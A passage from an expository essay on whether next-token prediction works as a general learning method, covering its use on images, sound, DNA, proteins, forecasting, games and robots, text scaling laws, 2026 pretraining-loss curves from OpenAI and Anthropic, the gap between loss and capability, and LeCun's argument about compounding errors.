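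The dispute is therefore mostly about transfer. An agent's own actions soon take it into situations nobody has written about, just as detours took the taxi model onto routes unlike those in its training data. A model trained on text can begin with much knowledge of what usually follows what, but it needs feedback from the world to find out where that knowledge is wrong, and a fixed collection of text can't provide that feedback.

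## Does the same method work on data other than language?

Cameras, microphones, DNA sequencers and game servers also produce long sequences of data, and the chain rule of probability applies to any sequence. If next-token prediction is a general learning method, it should work on these data with few changes.

The best evidence that the method works on other data would be a model trained on that data with the same objective as a language model and nearly the same network. Its loss would fall smoothly with scale, and it would have useful abilities that nobody trained it for. A high score is weaker evidence if the model was trained on right answers supplied by people or other programs.

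### Turning other data into tokens

Designers have to decide what counts as a token, and this takes more judgement for a photograph than for a web page:

| Data | Typical token | What designers choose |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The colour of a pixel, or a code for a small patch | Resolution, number of colours or codes, reading order |
| Sound | A loudness level, or a code for a short slice | Sampling rate, number of levels or codes |
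| Proteins | One of 20 amino acids | Which proteins to include, reading direction |
| DNA | One of four bases | Which species to include, length of context |
| Time series | A value rounded to one of several thousand levels | Scale, range and spacing of the levels |
| Chess | A move, or a character in a description of the board | Whether to include earlier moves |
| Robot actions | A joint torque rounded to one of about 1,000 levels | Scale, order of the joints, actions per second |

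DNA and proteins can already be written as sequences of letters. Sound has a natural order, but it contains far too many values to predict efficiently one at a time. WaveNet, a 2016 speech model from DeepMind, predicted 16,000 values for each second of audio. Later systems usually use a codec, a separate network that compresses each slice of sound into a few codes and can turn them back into audio. The language model then predicts the codes.

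The pixels in an image have no natural order, so designers usually arrange them row by row. As with the chess games described earlier, the order can affect what a network learns.

### Predicting pixels

Chen, Radford and colleagues introduced OpenAI's Image GPT in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020). They trained the GPT-2 design on ImageNet photographs without the labels, and gave it no information about which pixels were above or below one another. A standard 224 × 224 photograph has about 150,000 colour values, too many for attention to handle, so they shrank the images, in most experiments to 32 × 32 pixels, and reduced the colours to a palette of 512. Each 32 × 32 image became a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

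The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the classifier was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 94% for one fitted in the same way to a conventional network that had learned from ImageNet's labels. Image GPT had therefore learned a lot about objects from predicting pixels, and the classifier's accuracy rose as Image GPT's loss fell.

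Image GPT's results on ImageNet were less impressive. The largest model, with 6.8 billion parameters, reached 68.7% accuracy, or 72.0% when the classifier took its input from five of the model's layers. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph, reached 69.3% with 24 million parameters. But SimCLR needs people to choose alterations, such as cropping, that leave the subject recognisable. Image GPT relied less on human knowledge about images and used much more computation.

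### One formula for several kinds of data

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested whether the loss falls in the same way for different data. They trained transformers on images, video, images with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. In each case the results fitted an irreducible term plus a power law:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

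Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the estimated irreducible loss, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. For 32 × 32 images, L∞ is 2.20, N₀ is about 63 and α is 0.13. The formula gives a loss of 2.20 + 0.28 = 2.48 for a model with a million parameters, and 2.20 + 0.16 = 2.36 for one with 100 million.

| Data | L∞, in natural-log units per token | α | Fall in the second term when the model is ten times larger |
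|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 42% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 26% |
| Video, as codes | 1.01 | 0.24 | 42% |
| Mathematics problems harder than those in training | 0.28 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Text | No estimate | 0.07 | 15% |

For text, the last column refers to the whole loss, because even the largest models were too far from the limit to estimate L∞.

Images, video and mathematics worked best with networks that were about ten times narrower for their depth than language models. The fitted L∞ can be misleading. For mathematics it was 0.28, but every problem had one right answer, so a perfect model's loss would be zero.

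How the loss varied with position also depended on the type of data. In text and video it fell steadily as the context grew. In images it was highest for the first pixels and near the centre, presumably because the subject is usually there.

The image models' ability improved along with their loss. When the researchers fine-tuned them to classify ImageNet photographs, larger models made fewer errors, even at sizes where the prediction loss had almost stopped falling. Pretraining hardly helped the smallest models but helped the larger ones a great deal. This fits the earlier point that useful structure can account for a tiny share of the bits.

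### Generating images

Next-token prediction lost its early lead in image generation to diffusion models. OpenAI's first DALL·E, in 2021, generated each picture as a sequence of codes, but the company switched to diffusion for DALL·E 2 a year later. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it from the whole picture at each step, so it doesn't need to treat the picture as a sequence. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion led the field for the next few years.

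*Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) changed the order of prediction. Its model first predicts a coarse version of the whole picture and then progressively finer ones, producing all the tokens of each version at once. The loss followed a power law as the model grew, and the model did better than a comparable diffusion transformer on a standard ImageNet test.

Emu3, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2024, is a single transformer with 8 billion parameters that uses ordinary next-token prediction for text, images and video. Its codec turns a 512 × 512 image into 4,096 tokens, each chosen from 32,768 possible codes. In its developers' tests, Emu3 generated better images than SDXL, a leading open diffusion model from the previous year, and answered questions about images well. OpenAI returned to autoregressive image generation in 2025 with GPT-4o.

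Next-token prediction is therefore competitive again, but it now overlaps with other approaches. Emu3.5, released in 2025, was adapted to predict many image tokens in parallel, which made generation about 20 times faster. Even Emu3 depends on a codec trained to reconstruct images, not to predict tokens.

Results with speech are similar. Microsoft's VALL-E (2023) could imitate a new speaker from a three-second recording in its prompt, much as GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt. However, it used next-token prediction only for the first code for each slice of sound, and a second network predicted the remaining codes in parallel.

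### DNA and proteins

Genomes are a good test because they are long, have a natural order and contain no human writing. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes a model that was trained on 9 trillion DNA bases and can process up to a million bases at once. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters.

Evo 2 can predict whether a mutation is harmful without any training on that task. A user compares the probabilities that the model assigns to a gene with and without the mutation. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so they are rare in the training data, and the model usually assigns a lower probability to sequences that contain them. The method works for BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. The researchers also found features inside the model that correspond to the boundaries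 between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, although the training data did not mark these boundaries.

An earlier version, Evo, could also use context. In bacteria, genes with related functions are often close together. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers prompted Evo with the DNA around a gene so that it would generate new genes with a related function.

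Generated DNA is harder to assess. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* argued in 2025 that many tests of Evo 2 might measure recall of similar sequences in its training data, and that nobody had tested its generated genomes in living cells. Laboratory work has partly answered these objections. In March 2026, Stanford University (2025) added a note to its announcement reporting that Brian Hie's team had synthesised and tested some of the model's sequences, including messages in a form of Morse code. For designs of this kind, the team combined Evo 2 with a search guided by other predictive models. Hie's group had already reported in September 2025 making 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, from about 300 designs by Evo models fine-tuned on related viruses.

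Evo 2 combines attention with convolution to handle very long sequences, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. Because Evo 2 is not a standard transformer, the result supports next-token prediction as an objective more than it supports the transformer.

Autoregressive models can design proteins. In 2023, Madani and colleagues showed that several enzymes generated by their model ProGen worked in the laboratory. But the best-known protein language models, Meta's ESM family, learned by filling in masked amino acids instead of predicting the next one. This is a natural choice for analysing a protein, because the chain folds up and each amino acid can touch others that come before or after it in the sequence. Masked models can also generate proteins, and researchers used ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein, which they announced in 2024.

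### Forecasts and number theory

Time series, such as hourly electricity demand, need more preparation than DNA. Chronos, which Ansari and colleagues at Amazon introduced in 2024, divides each series by its average size and rounds the values to about 4,000 levels. A standard language-model transformer then learns to predict the next level. On 27 datasets it had not trained on, Chronos did about as well as models trained specifically on each one.

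Like the model of planetary orbits in the previous section, Chronos has to learn from the data that neighbouring levels are close together, because the usual loss doesn't treat a near miss as better than a large error. Amazon's next main version, Chronos-2 (2025), dropped single-value tokens and predicts a range of likely values for many future steps at once. Google's TimesFM is still autoregressive, but it predicts a block of values at a time. Both designs build in some knowledge about numbers.

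Number theory offers data whose rule is known exactly. In *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025) turned each whole number into a tree. Each distinct prime factor is a branch, and its exponent is factored in turn to form smaller branches. They then wrote the tree as a string of digits, with 1 for each step up a branch and 0 for each step down. Every prime becomes 10, and 12 (2² × 3) becomes 110010.

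The researchers trained a GPT-2 network on the trees for the numbers up to 100 billion, in order. It predicted about 40% of the following trees correctly, compared with just under 10% for a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical method. Accuracy was about the same for numbers around 10¹⁵, which are 10,000 times larger than any in training.

The network had also picked up the constraint that four numbers in a row can't all be free of repeated prime factors, because one of them is always divisible by 4. When the researchers inserted such impossible runs, the network gave the sequence a much lower probability. Much of its success probably comes from regular patterns like this one. But only about 30% of its predicted primes were correct, and a larger network was no more accurate, so this experiment shows that the method can learn from unfamiliar data but not that it improves smoothly with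 scale.

### Games and robots

Actions differ from other data because the goal is to act well, while prediction alone only imitates the recorded behavior. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by describing each step of a game with the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken, and training a GPT-style network to predict the actions. To get good play, the user enters a high future reward, and the network predicts what a player who went on to earn it would do.

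In a small example, Decision Transformer was trained only on random walks through a network of points, but it could find the shortest routes. On nine sets of simulated walking and running data, it averaged 74.7, where 100 is expert performance. CQL, a leading method of reinforcement learning from fixed data, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation averaged 46.4. Decision Transformer was competitive with CQL on three of the four Atari games tested, but on the fourth it scored 15 and CQL scored 104.

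Part of the method's success probably came from imitating the best attempts. When there was plenty of data, copying only the highest-scoring attempts often worked about as well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method's central limitation as difficulty with trajectory stitching, which means combining the good parts of different attempts into one that is better than any of them.

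*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on many kinds of data. Gato could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Text had 32,000 possible tokens, and the researchers rounded joint torques to 1,024 levels and gave them token numbers just above those for text. Gato scored more than half as well as an expert on over 450 of 604 tasks.

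Gato shows that one network and one format can cover very different tasks. It is weaker evidence that a network can discover skills by learning to predict, because most of the demonstrations came from specialised agents that had learned by reinforcement learning, and the researchers kept only the successful demonstrations. Gato also predicted only text and actions, not the images or other observations it received.

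In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without searching through future moves. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. But it learned by supervised learning from 15 billion estimates of how good each move was, not by predicting the next move in each game. The estimates came from Stockfish, a powerful chess engine that does search, and the transformer remained weaker than Stockfish.

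The same comparison included GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that had learned chess from game records in its training text. It was rated 1755 against programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles, compared with 95.4% for the specialised transformer. Although it played much worse, it is better evidence for next-token prediction. In another 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on the moves of players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500 when it always chose the most likely move. They attribute this to an effect like a majority vote, in which different players' mistakes cancel out.

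Robotics researchers have since built on language models. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) describes how Google created RT-2 by fine-tuning models already trained on images and text to output robot actions as tokens. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that an agent trained only on demonstrations rarely recovered well from its mistakes, and its developers added reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) was first trained on action tokens, but its final version produces smooth movements with a method related to diffusion.

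### Does training on text help with other data?

A stronger claim is that a network trained on text learns something useful for any sequence. The large text models that compressed photographs and speech are some evidence for this. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues tested the claim in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) by freezing nearly all of GPT-2's weights. For image classification, they trained only about 0.1% of the parameters, mainly those in the input and output layers.

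On seven tasks, including image recognition, arithmetic on lists and protein classification, the frozen network did about as well as transformers trained entirely on the task. On every task, it also did at least as well as a frozen network with random weights. On proteins, pretraining on text gave 12.7% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for random weights and 7.5% for pretraining on images.

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, showed that the main comparison was unfair. Lu and colleagues had used one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for almost everything, and it was too high for fully trained networks. With a suitable rate for each, the accuracy in per cent was:

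| Starting weights | Weights trained | Arithmetic on lists | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Few | 38.9 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2 | Few | 46.1 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random | All | 57.6 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-2 | All | 56.3 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Frozen networks performed much worse than fully trained ones. Text pretraining still helped every frozen network, and it helped fully trained networks on the hardest image task. So some of what GPT-2 learned transferred, but not enough to make it a universal processor of sequences.

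Time series forecasting gives less support for the method. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) took three forecasting systems built around language models and either removed the language model or replaced it with a small block trained from scratch with the rest of the system. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). The forecasting model Chronos also showed no benefit from starting with a language model's weights.

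### Next-token prediction or prediction in general?

Chen and colleagues trained Image GPT both to predict the next pixel and to fill in masked pixels, as BERT does with words, keeping the network and data the same. Next-pixel prediction gave better internal features, by about 6 percentage points on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, the masked version was slightly ahead, at 66.5% against 66.3%. Breccia and colleagues found that a network trained to fill in missing tokens could also learn the sequence of trees.

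Together with the success of diffusion for images and masking for proteins, this favours the broader explanation that networks can learn useful structure in many fields by predicting hidden or corrupted parts of the data, whether or not the hidden part is the next token. Most of these networks are transformers, but Evo 2 is not.

Next-token prediction has the same practical advantages over masking on other data as it does on text, and it lets one model combine text with images, sound or actions. These advantages matter most when the data have a natural order, as text and DNA do. For a photograph or a folded protein, the order is chosen mostly for convenience, and other ways of hiding the data work at least as well.

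## Does prediction keep improving with computation, and does ability follow?

The formula that Henighan and colleagues fitted to images and video came from earlier work on text, and the fifth step of the argument depends mainly on evidence from text. The evidence that loss keeps falling with more computation is older and more precise than the evidence that useful abilities follow.

### The first scaling laws for text

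In a 2020 OpenAI study, Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss fell as a power law with the number of parameters, training tokens or computation, provided that a shortage of the other two didn't limit the improvement. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

| What grows tenfold | Exponent | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
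| Computation, used as efficiently as possible | 0.050 | 11% |

These are steady but expensive gains, because each further 11% costs ten times as much computation as the one before.

A simple formula gives the computation for a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in total. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 15 trillion tokens, this comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵.

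A pure power law can't hold forever, since the loss would eventually fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws for data and computation would contradict each other at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. They guessed that the loss at that point, about 1.7 in natural-log units, might be close to the irreducible loss of their text.

### Chinchilla's correction

A fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. According to the 2020 scaling laws, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters.

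Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the cost of having a limited model and the third is the cost of having limited data. Their values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (Arora and Goyal's calculation used 1.61 for E.) To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but far more training text:

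| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Computation, by the formula above | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss, including E | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, compared with 60% for Gopher.

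The model size that minimises the fitted loss for a given amount of computation C grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), or about C^0.45. Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave exponents of about 0.5, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. In practice this means roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then use about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. The formula also implies that ten times the computation removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

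Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually towards the end of a run. The 2020 study had used one schedule for runs of different lengths, which made short runs look worse than they should have. Two studies from 2024 found other causes. Pearce and Song showed that much of the difference came from leaving out embedding parameters, which make up a large share of a small model's parameters. Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result, then removed the discrepancy by counting the computation in the last layer, shortening the initial warm-up and tuning the optimiser for each model size. They found that the learning-rate schedule was not essential to explaining the discrepancy.

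The Chinchilla fit also had errors. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed its data from a chart and obtained an irreducible loss of 1.82, though their fit still supported training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The irreducible loss is evidently much harder to measure than the rate at which loss falls with scale.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the computation used in training. A smaller model takes less computation to run, so developers with many users often train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

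### Forecasting a model before training it

The laws can also help predict the results of new runs. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Other abilities were harder to forecast. On a task about judging whether a bet had been wise, scores fell as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 did very well.

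In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that test scores can be forecast without using the loss. When they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests followed a simple power law in the training budget. This direct method extrapolated better than predicting the loss and then using it to predict the score. These results are good evidence that abilities improve with computation, at least within one family of models trained the same way.

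### The loss curves of 2026

For several years the leading companies kept their losses secret, and outsiders argued about whether pretraining had stopped improving. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexities of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics.

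Those are natural-log units, so a perplexity of e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 became one of e^0.76 ≈ 2.1. The fall of 0.23 looks small, but it applies to every token. Over 1,000 tokens of code it adds up to

0.23 × 1,000 / ln 2 ≈ 330 bits

or about 40 bytes. The newer model would need about 1,100 bits for the passage, and GPT-3.5 about 1,430. Put another way, it gives the passage that the programmers actually wrote a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times as high.

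Most of the improvement after GPT-4 came in a single year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, and that the steep fall began with GPT-5.3.

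Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is the company's chief science officer and was a lead author of the 2020 scaling laws. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
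| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss is on a different scale from OpenAI's, so only changes within each company are meaningful. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Mythos Preview to the November model it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year. That is two to three times as fast, a much smaller acceleration than OpenAI's, and part of it comes from comparing released models with one that Anthropic hasn't released.

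### Computation, algorithms or an artefact?

The curves clearly show that pretraining is still improving, but they are weaker evidence that computation is the reason, because both companies plotted the loss against time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would show directly how the loss changes with computation.

The shape of OpenAI's curve may also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that it was an artefact, since the test consists of code and newer models train on more code, which alone could improve their results. OpenAI has acknowledged that the held-out set is small. The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also distort the curve. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer tokens that are each harder to predict, so without a correction the chart would understate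 progress at that point.

The best check on Ord's concern comes from open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov measured the loss of 19 base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements agreed closely, and the study's main result hardly depended on the choice of text. Code therefore seems a fair stand-in for text in general, though OpenAI could have changed its mix of training data more sharply than the open developers did. The artefact probably doesn't explain the whole fall, but it could exaggerate the sudden bend.

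Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the other lead author of the 2020 laws, credited many of the recent gains to better algorithms. On 4 December 2026, McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, some of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

If so, a typical Claude model of 2026 used less than three times the computation Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. According to the Chinchilla formula, using 2.8 times as much computation removes only about 15% of the reducible loss. The statement also conflicts, at least for most of Anthropic's models, with the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for frontier pretraining that Mohri and colleagues cited.

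However, the wording leaves room for important exceptions. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes the claim stronger. But in a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows higher figures for Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. Those are the models behind the steep part of Anthropic's curve. McCandlish said that some of the models under the limit had advanced the frontier, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model, and the statement doesn't cover OpenAI's models.

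The computation counted for one training run also excludes what was used to develop the training method. Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress accounts for most recent gains, but that computation is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research because companies need so much of it to run experiments and make synthetic data. If so, computation drives progress partly by helping researchers find better training methods.

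*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates that also give algorithms a large role. They imply that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At the slowest of these rates, the same performance would need one-eighth as much computation after two years. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found a larger gain from better data than from better models in small training runs.

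The contributions of algorithms and computation are hard to separate because some algorithmic improvements help mainly in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might save about 10% of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ operations but three-quarters of it in a run of 10²⁵. The gap between LSTMs and transformers also widened with computation.

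This complicates the simplest version of the fifth step, in which developers get better models by repeating the same recipe with more computation. It is consistent with the version from Sutton, who favours clever algorithms that make good use of computation. The 2020 and 2022 laws are still the best evidence that computation alone lowers the loss, because little else changed in those experiments. The 2026 curves show that the loss can keep falling in frontier models, for a mixture of reasons that the companies have only partly disclosed.

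### Where ability and loss part

A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right with an average loss of 0.74 bits. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth. It gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.15 bits. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses such cases in general and shows that a more confident model must also be sufficiently more accurate to have a lower perplexity.

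A model can also have a higher loss without being less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Kaplan gives a more realistic example, in which developers change the learning rate at the end of pretraining in ways that can raise the loss without harming the model that comes out of reinforcement learning.

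In practice, the largest discrepancies come from post-training. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. 机器之心 reports both columns and notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
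|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The similar loss suggests that OpenAI built its early reasoning models on a base model very close to GPT-4o's, which would make this about as clean a comparison as the public figures allow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with a reasoning mode, similarly gained 10.5 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss.

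GPT-4.5 shows the effect of better pretraining alone, because OpenAI made it larger than GPT-4o but did not train it to reason at length. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, so better prediction brought more ability. It still scored 12 points lower than o3, even though o3 had a higher loss.

The same fall in loss doesn't always add the same number of points, though. If every fall of 0.028 added 10 points, the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50. The actual gain was 27, even though OpenAI had presumably improved its reinforcement learning as well. According to 机器之心, Cotra and Denain's analysis also found that the rise in OpenAI's capability scores had not sped up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in its loss. One possible reason is that a point on the index may represent more ability at the top of the scale than lower down. Another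 is that developers may need time to make full use of a better base model.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Its pretraining loss was almost flat at the time. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, which nostalgebraist interprets as a sign that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Some people instead attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that accelerate AI research, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

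### How much comes from each stage?

Ivanov's study of open models gives the most direct estimate. The 19 models were all reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers and fitted a linear formula:

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. It put c at 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), so a model would typically score about 7 points higher than one released a year earlier with an equally good base model. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that improvement (52%, interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

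The release date stands for everything else that changed over time, including reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought, imitation of stronger models' answers and any tuning towards the benchmarks. Nineteen models are also a small sample, and the estimate moved more when Ivanov looked at a single developer's models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Still, like the comparison of GPT-4o and o3, the result shows that loss explains a good part of ability but far from all of it. This matters for policy because Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to push the loss below common limits until they can monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a cap in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but warn that post-training could continue while the cap is in place.

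Reinforcement learning seems to add a different kind of improvement. Pachocki reports that letting a model write out a chain of thought greatly improves its answers to hard problems but does not lower its perplexity. Most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on a long calculation, so reasoning does little to help predict them. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to carry on through many steps, check its work and try again, which next-token prediction does little to reward.

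Reinforcement learning may improve a narrower range of abilities than pretraining does. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures of ability, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task. Pretraining improves prediction across nearly everything people write about, including subjects that no benchmark covers.

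The two stages therefore complement each other, and we can't use either company's figures to assign each a fixed share of the model's ability. Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining for its starting point, but it can turn the same base model into a much stronger system, as it did with o3. It also improves with computation and works on any task where a program can check the result. Its success therefore supports the bitter lesson, but weakens the claim that next-token prediction is enough by itself.

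It is not yet known whether further progress needs better base models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing ones into an AI researcher better than any human. The latest figures suggest that better pretraining still helps. Anthropic's November model had a loss 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's and scored 6.9 points higher. Fable 5.1 had a smaller gain over Fable 5, with almost no change in loss. The November model presumably had better post-training too, so we can't tell from this comparison how many of the 6.9 points came from better pretraining.

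## Do errors compound when a model writes one token at a time?

A lower loss means better predictions of single tokens, but people usually want a whole proof or program. Critics object to next-token prediction on two grounds. The first is that a model builds on its own output when it generates text, so small mistakes could accumulate until a long text is almost certain to be wrong. The second is that training always supplies the true earlier tokens, so the network may learn to continue a solution without learning to plan one. Greater accuracy at each step would reduce accumulated errors, but it wouldn't help a model that starts with the wrong plan.

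### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the objection about generation famous in 2023. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. A text of n tokens then stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the chance that every token is correct is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. A 90% chance of writing 1,000 correct tokens would require an e of about 0.0001. Training can lower e, but LeCun argues that it can't remove the problem while models write one token at a time. He would prefer a system that plans its answer by searching for the best one in an abstract form, then turns it into words.

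The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and impossible to correct later. According to PPC Land, LeCun states the independence assumption in his slides for a New York University seminar. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called it "a very strong assumption".

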